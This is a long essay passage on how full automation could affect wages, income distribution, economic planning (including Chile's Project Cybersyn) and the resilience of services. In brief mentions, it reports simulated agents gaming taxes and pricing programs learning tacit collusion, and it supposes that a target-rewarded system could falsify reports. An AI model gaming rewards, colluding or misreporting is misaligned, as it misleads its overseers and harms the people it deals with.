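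More machines could prevent this for a while. With nine machines per worker instead of three, the wage would be 4 when automation reaches three quarters. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. But after full automation, extra machines raise output and leave the wage at 1, so the labour share shrinks towards zero.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises simulations by Korinek and Suh. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise at first but collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, they start to collapse in the third year. But if enough human tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. Korinek and Suh add that a society could also keep labour scarce by reserving certain jobs, such as priest and judge, for people.

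Restrepo's model is more reassuring about wages. Once machines can do a person's work and computing power is plentiful, nobody will pay that person more for an hour's work than the computing power needed to do it could produce elsewhere. That cap is above zero, because computing power always has other uses. But as the supply of computing power grows, nearly all income goes to its owners. Restrepo cites estimates of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second for a human brain, and up to 10<sup>54</sup> for all the computers that an economy might eventually have.

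He nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If a small group moved to a zone without AI, they could produce as much as people did before AI. If that were more than they added to the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But in a competitive economy no rearrangement can raise output, so workers' total pay must already be at least as high as before.

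The invented economy shows how this can be true even when wages collapse. The final wage of 1 is no lower than the wage without any machines, but it is less than half of what workers earned at the peak. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, but workers today have already had some of the gains from automation. Thompson and colleagues consider it unclear whether going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers.

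The zone argument also assumes that only labour and computing power are scarce. If the zone needs land and minerals, it must compete for them with the AI economy. Restrepo recognises this but expects AI to expand the supply of such resources too.

Other results depend on whether machines can do everything. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), one essential physical task that only people can do is enough to keep the labour share above zero permanently, under a standard assumption about how physical and cognitive work combine. Cost could also delay automation. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision in which people remain cheaper than machines for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halves every year.

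Average wages could also be misleading. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, total labour income can shrink because there are fewer jobs, while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. A country could then report good average wages even though most of its adults earned no wages.

### Other ways to get a share

If wages stopped reaching most people, they could live on dividends from capital. A labour share of zero would not matter much if everybody owned an equal part of the machines, but at present they do not. Trammell reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and that 42% owned no stocks in 2022. Poorer households that do have wealth often hold it in a house, which would gain little value from a boom in robots.

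Trammell uses the Gini coefficient to describe the consequence for inequality. It runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. US income before redistribution has a coefficient of 0.42. If all income came from capital, he suggests the coefficient might settle at around 0.95, even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice, richer people tend to save more and earn better returns, which would widen the gap further. *Uneven Growth* adds that automation itself raises the return on wealth and makes stagnant wages more likely.

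A government could own capital for everyone. Autor and Kausik point to Norway, which invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most Norwegians. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it.

Cash transfers redistribute income through taxes without changing ownership. In the US, paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of current output. An economy several times richer could easily afford this if it could collect the money. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood warn that today's tax systems rely mainly on labour income, so revenue may fall when the need for redistribution is greatest. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they conclude that the main tax burden will have to move away from labour. Trammell favours a steeply progressive tax on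 capital and thinks it would have to be global.

Free public services provide the goods themselves. They suit health care and schooling, where people need very different amounts and may choose badly. They also have an advantage where supply is fixed. If everyone in a crowded city receives an extra $1,000 a month, landlords may take much of it by raising rents, but a tenant in free public housing pays no rent. However, officials decide what is on offer, and people wait in line instead of paying more.

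Under all three alternatives, someone else has to keep agreeing to pay or provide. Wages have the advantage that workers can withhold their labor, and the loss of that leverage is a large part of the case against a machine-run economy.

### Two cash programmes

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund, ran one of the largest American trials of unconditional cash. Researchers randomly assigned 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois to two groups. From late 2020 to late 2023, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month.

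*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payment lowered participation in the labour market by 2 percentage points and working time by 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week. Recipients' income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, or about an eighth of the transfer. They spent more time on leisure and did not end up in better jobs. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the money greatly reduced stress and hunger in the first year, but that these benefits then faded.

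Alaska has paid a dividend to nearly all its residents, including children, since 1982. The money comes from a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue, and in most years each person gets between $1,000 and $2,000. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had tracked Alaska's before the dividend began. They found no effect on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation they offer is that people spend the dividend locally, which creates jobs and offsets any wish to work less.

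Both programmes are decent evidence that people don't stop working as soon as they receive free money, but neither tests a world without work. OpenResearch's participants knew that the payments would end after three years, and few people could live on $12,000 a year. They also lived among people who still worked and expected other adults to have jobs. Alaska's dividend is permanent and nearly universal, but far too small to replace a wage. In both cases people could still find jobs, and other people's work produced the goods that recipients bought.

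A government can cut a dividend that people depend on. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld his power to do so.

### Two versions of abundance and their owners

Socialists and technology executives have both promised abundance through automation. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), Aaron Bastani expects solar power, asteroid mining, gene editing and lab-grown food to make necessities extremely cheap. He thinks private owners would keep such goods artificially scarce to charge for them, so ownership has to change first. In his plan, as *Rising With the Robots* (Cox, 2020) describes it, workers would own local firms financed by local banks and credit unions, and a nationalised central bank would ensure that the money was distributed fairly. Bastani also wants economic planning and free basic services such as housing,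 transport and health care.

Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) proposes keeping companies private but giving the public a stake in them. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land. Altman estimated that after about ten years this could give each American adult $13,500 a year. In 2024 he suggested instead giving everyone a portion of an AI system's computing power to use, sell or donate.

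Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is less specific about distribution. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and wrote that a large universal basic income might be part of the answer if human work lost its economic value. He is more worried in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he discusses job losses and concentrated wealth in a section named after Vonnegut's *Player Piano* and argues for progressive taxation and large-scale giving. He and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

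At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, Elon Musk predicted that within 10 to 20 years work would be optional, like playing a sport, and that money would eventually stop mattering. He recommended Banks's Culture novels as a picture of this future, but added that electricity and raw materials would still be limited.

| | Who owns the machines | How people get a share |
|---|---|---|
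| Bastani | Workers, local bodies and the state | Free services and worker-owned firms |
| Altman | Companies, with the public holding some shares | Yearly payments or computing power |
| Amodei | Companies | Taxes and giving, with details left open |
| Musk | Companies | A "universal high income" as goods become very cheap |

The executives assume that private owners will accept heavy taxes or give a great deal away, at a time when those owners will be richer than anyone has ever been. Bastani assumes that publicly owned industries will answer to the public, though many nationalised industries did not. Musk's version relies most on falling prices, but the owner of a robot that costs almost nothing to run can still charge for its work. Control also matters to Musk, who told Tesla investors in October 2025 that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" without strong influence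 over it.

Cox also describes Peter Frase's *Four Futures* (2016), which takes full automation as given and asks separately whether resources are abundant and whether society is equal. Abundance with equality gives communism, and abundance with hierarchy gives "rentism", in which owners charge everyone else for access. In this scheme, the predictions about cheap energy and clever robots don't determine which of those two futures people would get.

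### Living well without having to work

John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) argues that people should welcome the end of paid work. He thinks most jobs put workers under someone else's power, take up too much of their lives and distribute rewards unfairly, and that individual workers can do little to change this. He worries more about automation outside work, because if machines also make discoveries and solve moral and political problems, people's efforts will have little effect on what happens in the world.

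Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia over having people merge with machines to keep up with them. In a virtual utopia, people devote themselves to games, crafts and communities that have their own goals, and accept that the results have little effect on anything outside them. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

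Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes a world in which people don't need jobs from one in which they don't need to make any effort at all. In the second world, a pill gives them the benefits of exercise, and a robot raises their children better than they could. Even a hobby such as gardening loses part of its point if a machine can immediately produce a better garden.

Bostrom answers that several kinds of value would survive. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals. Traditions and promises would also give them reasons to act in person. For example, someone who wants to honour a dead parent can't get the same result by sending a robot to the grave.

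Whether artificial goals are enough depends partly on temperament, but chess gives some reason for optimism. Millions of people still care about playing well, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Most of them, however, have other things in their lives that matter to somebody else, so it's harder to say how chess would feel to a person who had only games.

The evidence on unemployment seems to count against Danaher and Bostrom. Paul and Moser's *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (2009) combined hundreds of studies and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people, against 16% of those with jobs. Long-term studies indicated that job loss was part of the cause. But unemployed people usually lose income too, and they have to look for work while living among people who think they should have a job. The harm was smaller in countries with more equal incomes and better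 unemployment protection.

In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) separated the lack of work from the shame of unemployment by following long-term unemployed people in Germany as they reached retirement. These people had no job before or after, yet they became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they could call themselves retired.

Retirement also seems to suit many people. *Does Retirement Improve Health and Life Satisfaction?* (Gorry, Gorry and Slavov, 2018) used the ages at which Americans become eligible for pensions to separate the effects of retirement from those of the poor health that often leads to it. The study found that retirement improved health and life satisfaction.

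Retired people, however, can usually look back on a working life, and others think they deserve their leisure. A child in a fully automated economy would never have either. Keynes looked for evidence among the rich of his time, whom he called an advance guard of the leisured future, and concluded that most of them had failed disastrously at using their leisure. He still expected people to learn with practice.

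The premise is therefore plausible for people with a secure income in a society that respects them without a job. Nobody has shown that it holds for a whole population over a lifetime. It also requires only that work be optional. Restrepo expects that people could still do jobs such as hospitality and live performance. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people may want more fulfilling work as they get richer, in which case full automation would take away something they increasingly value.

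### Whether the gain outweighs the loss

The best reason for wanting automation to end scarcity is how badly many people live now. Someone who is chronically hungry, or whose job is wrecking their back, has more urgent worries than losing a sense of purpose. Critics of abundance are usually well fed, and they should be careful about asking others to stay poor to preserve that sense of purpose.

Restrepo's model is favourable to workers' incomes, but his paper ends with what workers would lose. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a fully automated economy, he writes, "we would not be missed." Some people might find this a relief, though for others being needed is a large part of what makes work bearable.

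Some of the losses could undo the gains. If owners of AI systems turn their wealth into overwhelming political power, as Thompson and colleagues fear, people may stop receiving even the wages that the models predict, and may have little power to demand transfers instead. Lost skills could also make a breakdown much more harmful, and because steady supply hides that risk, people could overestimate the net benefit of automation for a long time.

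A society could choose a course between present conditions and full automation as fast as possible. It could automate more slowly, which Korinek and Suh calculate could bring workers significant gains but would give up a growing fraction of output. It could also automate most of its production while paying some people to maintain a working fallback. Either choice would make it somewhat poorer than it could be. How much wealth it should be willing to give up depends on how often automated systems fail and whether people could still repair them.

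## Whether machines could keep an economy steady

Producing enough over a year does not guarantee enough in any particular week. To keep people steadily supplied, machines would have to forecast demand, make the right amount of every input, hold reserves in case the forecast is wrong, and correct the plan before the reserves run out. Markets now do most of this without anyone overseeing the whole. Shops guess what they will sell, factories order materials, warehouses hold stock, and prices rise when something runs short. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central planner could do the same work, and most of their arguments apply equally to a machine planner.

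### A plan for two goods

Imagine an economy that makes only energy and machine parts. Each unit of energy uses up 0.2 units of energy and 0.1 units of parts. Each unit of parts uses up 0.3 units of energy and 0.4 units of parts. Households want 45 units of each every month. The planner cannot simply order 45 of each, because the factories would use some of it themselves. If *E* and *P* are the total amounts of energy and parts, the plan has to satisfy two equations:

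*E* = 0.2*E* + 0.3*P* + 45

*P* = 0.1*E* + 0.4*P* + 45

The solution is to make 90 units each of energy and parts. The factories use 45 units of energy (18 to make energy and 27 to make parts) and 45 units of parts (9 and 36), which leaves 45 of each for households.

Now suppose that a unit of parts really needs 0.4 units of energy. The parts factory uses 36 units of energy instead of 27, and households get only 36, a fifth less than they wanted. The planner solved its equations correctly, but they understated the energy needed to make parts, so a faster computer would not have prevented the shortage. The right plan is to produce about 102 units of energy and 92 of parts.

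The planner can get close to it without finding the mistake. In the table, it just adds whatever households lacked the month before.

| Month | Energy made | Parts made | Energy left for households | Parts left for households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 36 | 45 |
| 2 | 99 | 90 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| 3 | 100.8 | 90.9 | 44.3 | 44.5 |

By the third month households are within 2% of what they wanted. A reserve of 13 units of energy and 3 of parts would cover every shortfall, so households need never notice the error. This works only if the power stations can produce more and little else changes in the meantime. It also does not identify the source of the error, because households would be short by the same 9 units in the first month if the power stations were the ones using more energy than they reported.

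A real economy has millions of products. With 10 million of them, the standard textbook method takes roughly 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> multiplications, or several minutes on one of the fastest supercomputers. Most products use few others directly, so a method that corrects an estimate in rounds takes much less work. If each product uses a hundred others, one round takes a billion multiplications, and an ordinary computer can do a hundred rounds in minutes. Computing power is therefore no longer a serious obstacle to making a plan whose inputs and outputs match. Finding the best such plan is harder, especially when some choices are all or nothing, such as whether to build a railway.

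### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The railway example comes from the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, whose article *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) began the socialist calculation debate. Mises imagined a state that owns all the coal, iron and machinery. People can still swap the consumer goods they receive, so a cigar might come to be worth five cigarettes. But nobody trades coal or iron, so these have no prices. Building a railway uses labour, coal and iron, and running it saves different amounts of each. Mises argued that without prices to put these amounts in a common unit, the state cannot tell whether the railway saves more than it uses. It can still order the railway on a vague estimate, but it will not be able to judge afterwards whether the decision was right.

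The two-good plan contains no prices, which seems to refute him, but it avoids his problem because there is only one way to make each good. Suppose engineers offer a new way of making parts that uses 0.1 units less energy and 0.1 units more parts. If a unit of either good also takes an hour of direct labour, adding up the labour at every stage gives about 1.56 hours for a unit of energy and 2.44 for a unit of parts. The new method would add more labour than it saves, and the planner could work that out without a market.

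Mises considered valuing goods by the hours of labour they take to make, and rejected the idea. In his example, two goods each take ten hours, but one uses twice as much of a scarce raw material, so counting hours would wrongly give them the same value. Mathematicians later found a way round this problem with "shadow prices". The shadow price of an input is the amount by which one more unit of it would improve the plan, and a computer can calculate it for raw materials as well as labour. But the calculation needs accurate figures on every available method of production, and somebody has to define what counts as an improvement.

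Mises allowed one exception, for an economy in which the same events recurred forever. Such an economy could keep repeating a good plan it had inherited from a market, but he thought no real economy was like that.

Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. It would set a price for each input and tell managers to treat it as given, then raise the price if there was a shortage and lower it if there was a surplus. About thirty years later, Lange thought his answer had become much simpler, because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market slow and prone to swings, though he accepted that some problems might be too large for any computer and that actual sales would still have to confirm a computer's forecasts for consumer goods. In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, Cottrell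 and Cockshott (1993) reopened the debate by asking how much later advances in computing should change its conclusions.

By then Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, had given a reason why better computers might not settle the matter. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the main difficulty is that nobody has the figures to put into the equations. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper knows which steamer is leaving half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Statistics lose this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. The planner's figure of 0.3 units of energy might be an accurate average of an old factory and a new one, but still be wrong for the factory that has to fill the next order.

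Hayek uses tin as an example of how prices help. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price goes up. Thousands of firms then use less of it or switch to something else, and hardly any of them need to know why. He also argues that an economy's total output stays steady because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver, and not because random changes cancel out.

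*The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* (2014), which takes the Austrian side, argues that economists turned this into a computing problem by assuming that all the information was available and unchanging. This is a fair criticism of Lange's later reply. It is less clear how much of Hayek's argument would hold in a machine-run economy. Sensors can now record which ship is half empty and which machine is idle. If machines also ran the factories, much of the knowledge that Hayek attributed to individuals would already be in control systems, which could transmit it in full detail instead of as averages.

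Household wants are different, because often nobody has recorded them. A family may not know whether it would rather have warmer bedrooms or longer showers until it has to choose. Sales figures show only what people chose from the goods on offer, at the prices of the day. In the two-good economy, a planner could meet every order for energy and parts for years while everybody would have preferred a third good that no one had thought of making. The monthly corrections would not help, because no shortage would appear. Someone has to try out the new good and risk wasting the materials. Machines could do that too, but only if their instructions let them spend resources on things nobody has asked for.

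### Chile's Project Cybersyn

Chile tried to manage part of its economy with a computer between 1971 and 1973, under its elected socialist president, Salvador Allende. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) reconstructs the project from archives and interviews with people who built it. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over the major mining firms and 68 other companies, and it was struggling to run them. It divided the management jobs among the governing parties, and some of the new managers were unqualified or corrupt. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, invited the British consultant Stafford Beer to help. Beer specialised in applying cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, to management.

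Their design had four parts:

- Cybernet was a network of telex machines, which sent typed messages between the firms and the development agency in Santiago.
- Cyberstride was software that checked production figures for unusual values and trends.
- CHECO was a simulator for trying out economic policies.
- The operations room had seven chairs facing one another, with screens around them for displaying the results.

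Engineers visited each factory and picked about five figures to watch, such as raw materials used. They also counted absences as a measure of "social unease". When a figure left its normal range, Cyberstride was supposed to warn only the factory's own manager. If he did not fix the problem within a set time, the warning would go to the level above. Beer thought this would let factories run themselves most of the time while still allowing the government to step in.

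Allende's government regularly used only Project Cybersyn's telex network, according to Medina. The simulator remained experimental, and the operations room shown in photographs never became operational. As Cosma Shalizi points out in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), his notes on Medina's later book, the room's screens showed slides hand-drawn by designers. Cyberstride did run, on the one mainframe available, but Shalizi judges that its results came too late to give early warning of problems. Factory managers therefore had little reason to keep sending it figures.

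Managers also lost the promised head start to deal with problems alone. One engineer told Medina that his office sent the results straight to the development agency without telling the factory managers. In her book, though, as Shalizi quotes it, the staff alerted the factory, the agency and the project's director at the same time.

By May 1973 the system covered 26.7% of the nationalised industries "to some degree", and these brought in half the sector's revenue. Medina takes the figures from Allende's message to Congress, so they are the government's account of its success.

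### The October strike

In October 1972 about 40,000 truck drivers went on strike, and shopkeepers and professional associations joined them in trying to shut down the economy. Flores set up an emergency centre where staff handled around 2,000 telex messages a day. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes how the messages helped officials find out which roads were open and send fuel, materials and trucks where people most needed them. An official credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks, but this claim rests on a single interview thirty years later.

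Historians and other writers disagree about how much difference this made. Medina considers the network vital to the government's response but accepts that one can question how much the project did to hold off the wider crisis. Shalizi thinks it gave the government time and a better bargaining position, but points out that the strike ended in a political compromise, when Allende brought generals into his cabinet. He adds that telegrams would have worked as well, since the coordination seems to have used neither Cyberstride nor the operations room. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) is harsher and calls the project "a masterful branding effort".

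Edwards tried to measure the effect in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*. The strike cut industrial output by roughly 9%. Edwards used a model to predict how much each of twenty sectors would lose, and the four that the government prioritized did better than predicted by an average of 17 index points. When he shuffled the priority label among the sectors at random, about one shuffle in ten produced a gap as large as the real one, so the evidence is suggestive but weak. The gains were also concentrated in sectors with state-owned firms, simple supply chains and military help with distribution, which makes it hard to separate the telex machines' contribution from the military's.

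A second truckers' strike followed in August 1973. Officials could still use the network to see where the trucks were, but they could not use it to stop people from attacking them. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew Allende and later dismantled the room.

Cybersyn was therefore a weak test of central planning. It never calculated what each factory should make, and when a warning came, managers and officials had to find another supplier themselves. The useful part of the system let people with local knowledge tell each other what they had and what they needed, which fits Hayek's argument better than Lange's. Its production figures also could not capture the inflation, hoarding and loss of foreign credit in Chile's crisis, and Flores himself came to think that the system could not manage such problems.

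### Planning inside large firms

Some socialists think companies have already settled the debate. Cox describes a 2019 book by Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski about Walmart, which plans its internal supply chain centrally and shares information with its suppliers so they can keep it stocked. Phillips and Rozworski argue that a society could use such methods for public ends, provided people took part democratically at every stage rather than leaving decisions to a few planners or an algorithm.

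Walmart does show that an organisation can coordinate an enormous number of products by plan, but its example does not answer Mises, who discussed large firms in 1920. A firm's departments can compare their costs, he wrote, because markets outside the firm put prices on the labour and materials they use. Walmart's planners know what a truck journey costs because other companies also buy truck journeys. They learn they have been wasteful when a competitor sells the same goods for less. A single planner running everything would have to generate these comparisons itself.

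Firms also have an easier task than the planner of a whole economy. A retailer can stop selling a product it cannot supply reliably, and its customers can go elsewhere, but a planner responsible for everybody's insulin cannot stop supplying it.

### AI planners and markets of AI agents

AI could improve a planner's forecasts and read complaints and maintenance reports that earlier planners would have had to reduce to numbers. Experiments with AI in charge of economic policy are still small. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng and colleagues had one learning program set taxes in a simulated economy while other programs, acting as workers, learned to gather materials, trade and build houses. The resulting taxes balanced equality and productivity better than the standard formulas the researchers compared them with, even though the simulated workers learned to game the taxes. But the researchers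 had defined a good result exactly before they started and could measure it perfectly, and a planner for a real country could do neither.

A market of AI agents would have no central planner. Each household and factory could have an agent that bought and sold on its behalf, much as the automated steelmaker in the Production Web scenario deals with other automated firms. The knowledge would stay dispersed, as Hayek wanted, and prices would adjust in seconds. An agent could ask its household what it wants instead of waiting to see what it buys.

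Early results suggest that such markets may not behave like the ones Hayek had in mind. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft Research, had AI agents buy from other AI agents in a simulated market. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. Suppliers in such a market would put their effort into replying quickly.

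Better models may well overcome this bias, but high prices could be harder to fix. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing programs compete repeatedly in a simulation. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, by punishing any rival that cut its price. If programs like these set the price of tin, buyers would use less of it even though there was plenty. More capable agents might be even better at keeping prices high, since this benefits the sellers they work for.

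### False reports and the choice of goals

People who stand to gain may also mislead the planner. Suppose the parts factory in the two-good economy needs 0.3 units of energy for each unit of parts but reports 0.4. The planner orders 102 units of energy and 92 of parts, and households receive the full 45 of each. The factory has about 9 units of energy left over, which it can keep for emergencies or trade for favours. Nobody goes short, so the monthly corrections never reveal the lie. Shalizi raises the same worry about Cybersyn, where managers could have altered their figures to hide problems or get easier targets if the system had become important enough to make this worthwhile.

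Automated meters would make some lies harder, but the people who own or configure a factory's systems would still have reasons to adjust the reported figures. A system rewarded for meeting targets could also learn to report false figures without anyone intending it. Markets have an advantage here because a factory that pays for its energy loses money by hoarding it. Without a market, the planner needs independent inspectors who understand the factory.

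Even honestly reported figures do not determine what an economy should aim for. Mises himself wrote that when a waterworks would spoil a beautiful waterfall, prices cannot show how much the waterfall matters, so people have to weigh it directly. An automated planner could do this only if someone specified how much the waterfall matters relative to cheaper water. People also change their minds, so a planner would need updated weights to keep the economy's steady output in line with what they want.

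Beer's system faced the same question in 1971. When he explained his five-level model to Allende, he had reserved the top level for the president. Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people), as Medina recounts. It was a generous answer, but in practice the government would have set the goals. In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar systems for them, presumably with other goals in mind. (Who owns the planner, and what the owner can do with that position, is a separate question.)

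Beer did try to give ordinary people a way to respond. He designed a meter for their homes that they could turn to show whether they were pleased with what a politician was saying on television, though the project never got beyond a few prototypes. People could have used the meter to show that they disliked a policy, but not to propose a different one.

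## How steady services fail suddenly

In the two-good economy, a reserve of 13 units of energy helped keep the planner's mistake from reaching households. If nobody needs that reserve for ten years, it starts to look like waste, and a planner under orders to cut costs will run it down. Households will not notice, because they will still get their 45 units every month until the next mistake, which will reach them in full.

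### Steadiness and resilience

The ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished stability from resilience in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). He defined stability as the ability to return to equilibrium quickly and with little fluctuation after a disturbance, and resilience as the ability to absorb changes and persist. One of his examples is the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that feeds on the fir forests of eastern Canada. It is rare for decades, then multiplies and kills most of the mature fir over large areas. Between outbreaks the fir crowds out spruce and birch, and each outbreak lets them recover. The forest is very unstable, but the same species have survived repeated outbreaks.

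Nobody would run a waterworks this way, because people need water every day and cannot wait for the supply to recover as slowly as a forest does. Holling's distinction still matters for the town in the first section, whose taps had run for ten years. A waterworks with a 5% chance of failing each year has about a 60% chance of running for ten years without a failure. With 95% confidence, a ten-year record like the town's rules out only annual failure rates above about 26%, and only if nothing about the waterworks has changed.

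When a steady service fails suddenly, something has usually changed beforehand. Suppose the town starts with two days of stored water (*T* = 2) and a contract for tankers that would arrive in one day (*S* = 1). After some quiet years, the council leaves half the tank empty to save on upkeep, so *T* falls to 1. It also lets the tanker contract lapse, and finding other tankers would take four days, so *S* rises to 4. The crew stops practising on the pumps. The taps run as before and the bill goes down. At the start, a three-day outage would have harmed nobody, but now it would leave people without water for two days.

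None of these decisions is foolish by itself. An unused reserve costs money every year, while its benefit comes only in a bad year, and some reserves really are too large. But the council can't learn which ones from years when it needed none of them.

### Normal accidents and cascades

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step quickly follows another, with little slack and few substitutes.

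A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff usually have time to work out what has gone wrong. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can predict how it would fail. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults can combine in ways that no procedure covers, and faster than anyone can understand. Perrow called such accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they follow from how the system is built. He also warned that safety devices add new interactions and can themselves cause accidents.

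La Porte and Consolini (1991) replied in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* that some organisations run such systems with remarkably few accidents. They studied American air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where crews train constantly and watch closely for small errors. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because researchers have no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling and can easily find both after an accident. The two sides may be closer than they seem, because the reliable organisations depended on spare staff and constant practice, which a cost-cutting manager is tempted to remove after a long quiet period.

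Failures can also spread between networks that depend on each other. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) starts from the 2003 blackout in Italy, in which power stations shut down, communication equipment lost electricity, and more power stations then failed because they had lost communications. In the paper's model, every node in one network has a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network.

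Suppose a network's links are random and each node has four on average. The network keeps a large connected part until random failures have removed 75% of its nodes. If two such networks depend on each other, they collapse after random failures have removed about 39% of the nodes in one of them. Just before the collapse, about 31% of nodes still work, and a slight further loss brings that to zero. An operator watching the number of working nodes would therefore get little warning.

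Real power grids do not fail exactly like this, because electricity follows physical laws that the model leaves out. The model also assumes that no node can work without its partner. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) found that when enough nodes can work alone, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline. A battery at a telephone mast or a hand-operated valve can provide this independence.

### Two suppliers and the service behind them

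The usual protection against failure is a second supplier. If two suppliers are each down 1% of the time, independently, both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%. That is less than an hour a year. Now suppose that both also need a third service, such as a cloud provider, which is down 0.5% of the time. Customers lose both suppliers whenever that service fails, and also in the rare hours when it works but both suppliers have faults of their own:

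0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

This is about 0.51%, or roughly fifty times as much. The cloud provider is a shared point of failure, meaning that seemingly separate services rely on it and stop together when it fails.

| Arrangement | Time with no supply | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent suppliers | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two suppliers that need the same service | 0.51% | 45 |
| Three suppliers that need the same service | 0.50% | 44 |
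| Two suppliers, with an independent backup for the shared service | 0.0125% | 1.1 |

A third supplier barely helps, while a backup for the shared service removes almost all the extra risk. But customers may not know they need one, because a supplier's total downtime doesn't show how much of it came from a shared cause. If two suppliers are each down 1% of the time, both would be down together 0.01% of the time if their outages were independent, but about 0.5% of the time if half of that downtime came from a shared cause.

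In January 2023 a damaged file stopped the US system that sends safety notices to pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide. Moneycontrol's *FAA links computer outage to procedural error* cites people familiar with a review of the outage, who said the file had also corrupted the backup. Canada's notice system failed the same day, apparently by coincidence, but Canadian flights continued because staff could share the notices by phone and fax.

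In September 2025, two cut cables took out the primary and secondary data paths for Dallas's two main airports. The FAA said its contractor L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked (CBS News, *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*). A year later, a telecom failure and an accidentally cut backup line together delayed more than 1,000 flights on the East Coast (CNA, *Thousands of US flights snarled before FAA resolves telecom problem*, 2026).

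### Microsoft, 12 November 2026

At 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026, people around the world began to lose access to Outlook email. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, attributes it to three main factors.

The first dates from July, when Microsoft began installing a fix on its gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to services such as email. The fix had a defect that could leave a server's processes waiting for one another until the server stopped responding. It reached servers worldwide over several weeks and did no visible harm for more than three months. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they used different traffic patterns and ran on less powerful machines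 than the newer servers, where the defect was most likely to appear.

About 15 hours before the outage, the chat and meeting service Teams switched from one of Microsoft's two gateway systems to the other. The second gateway also carried Exchange Online, the service behind Outlook email. Microsoft routinely makes such switches to avoid disruption. Nearly 14% of the second gateway's capacity was already out of service because of an unrelated problem, which Microsoft wrote "had no impact on its own".

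Each factor could be harmless alone. Suppose, for example, that 100 servers share 80 units of traffic. A sound server can carry 1 unit and a defective one 0.95.

- With 14 servers out, each of the others carries 0.93 units.
- With all the servers working and 4 extra units from Teams, each carries 0.84.
- With 14 servers out and the extra traffic, each carries 0.98.

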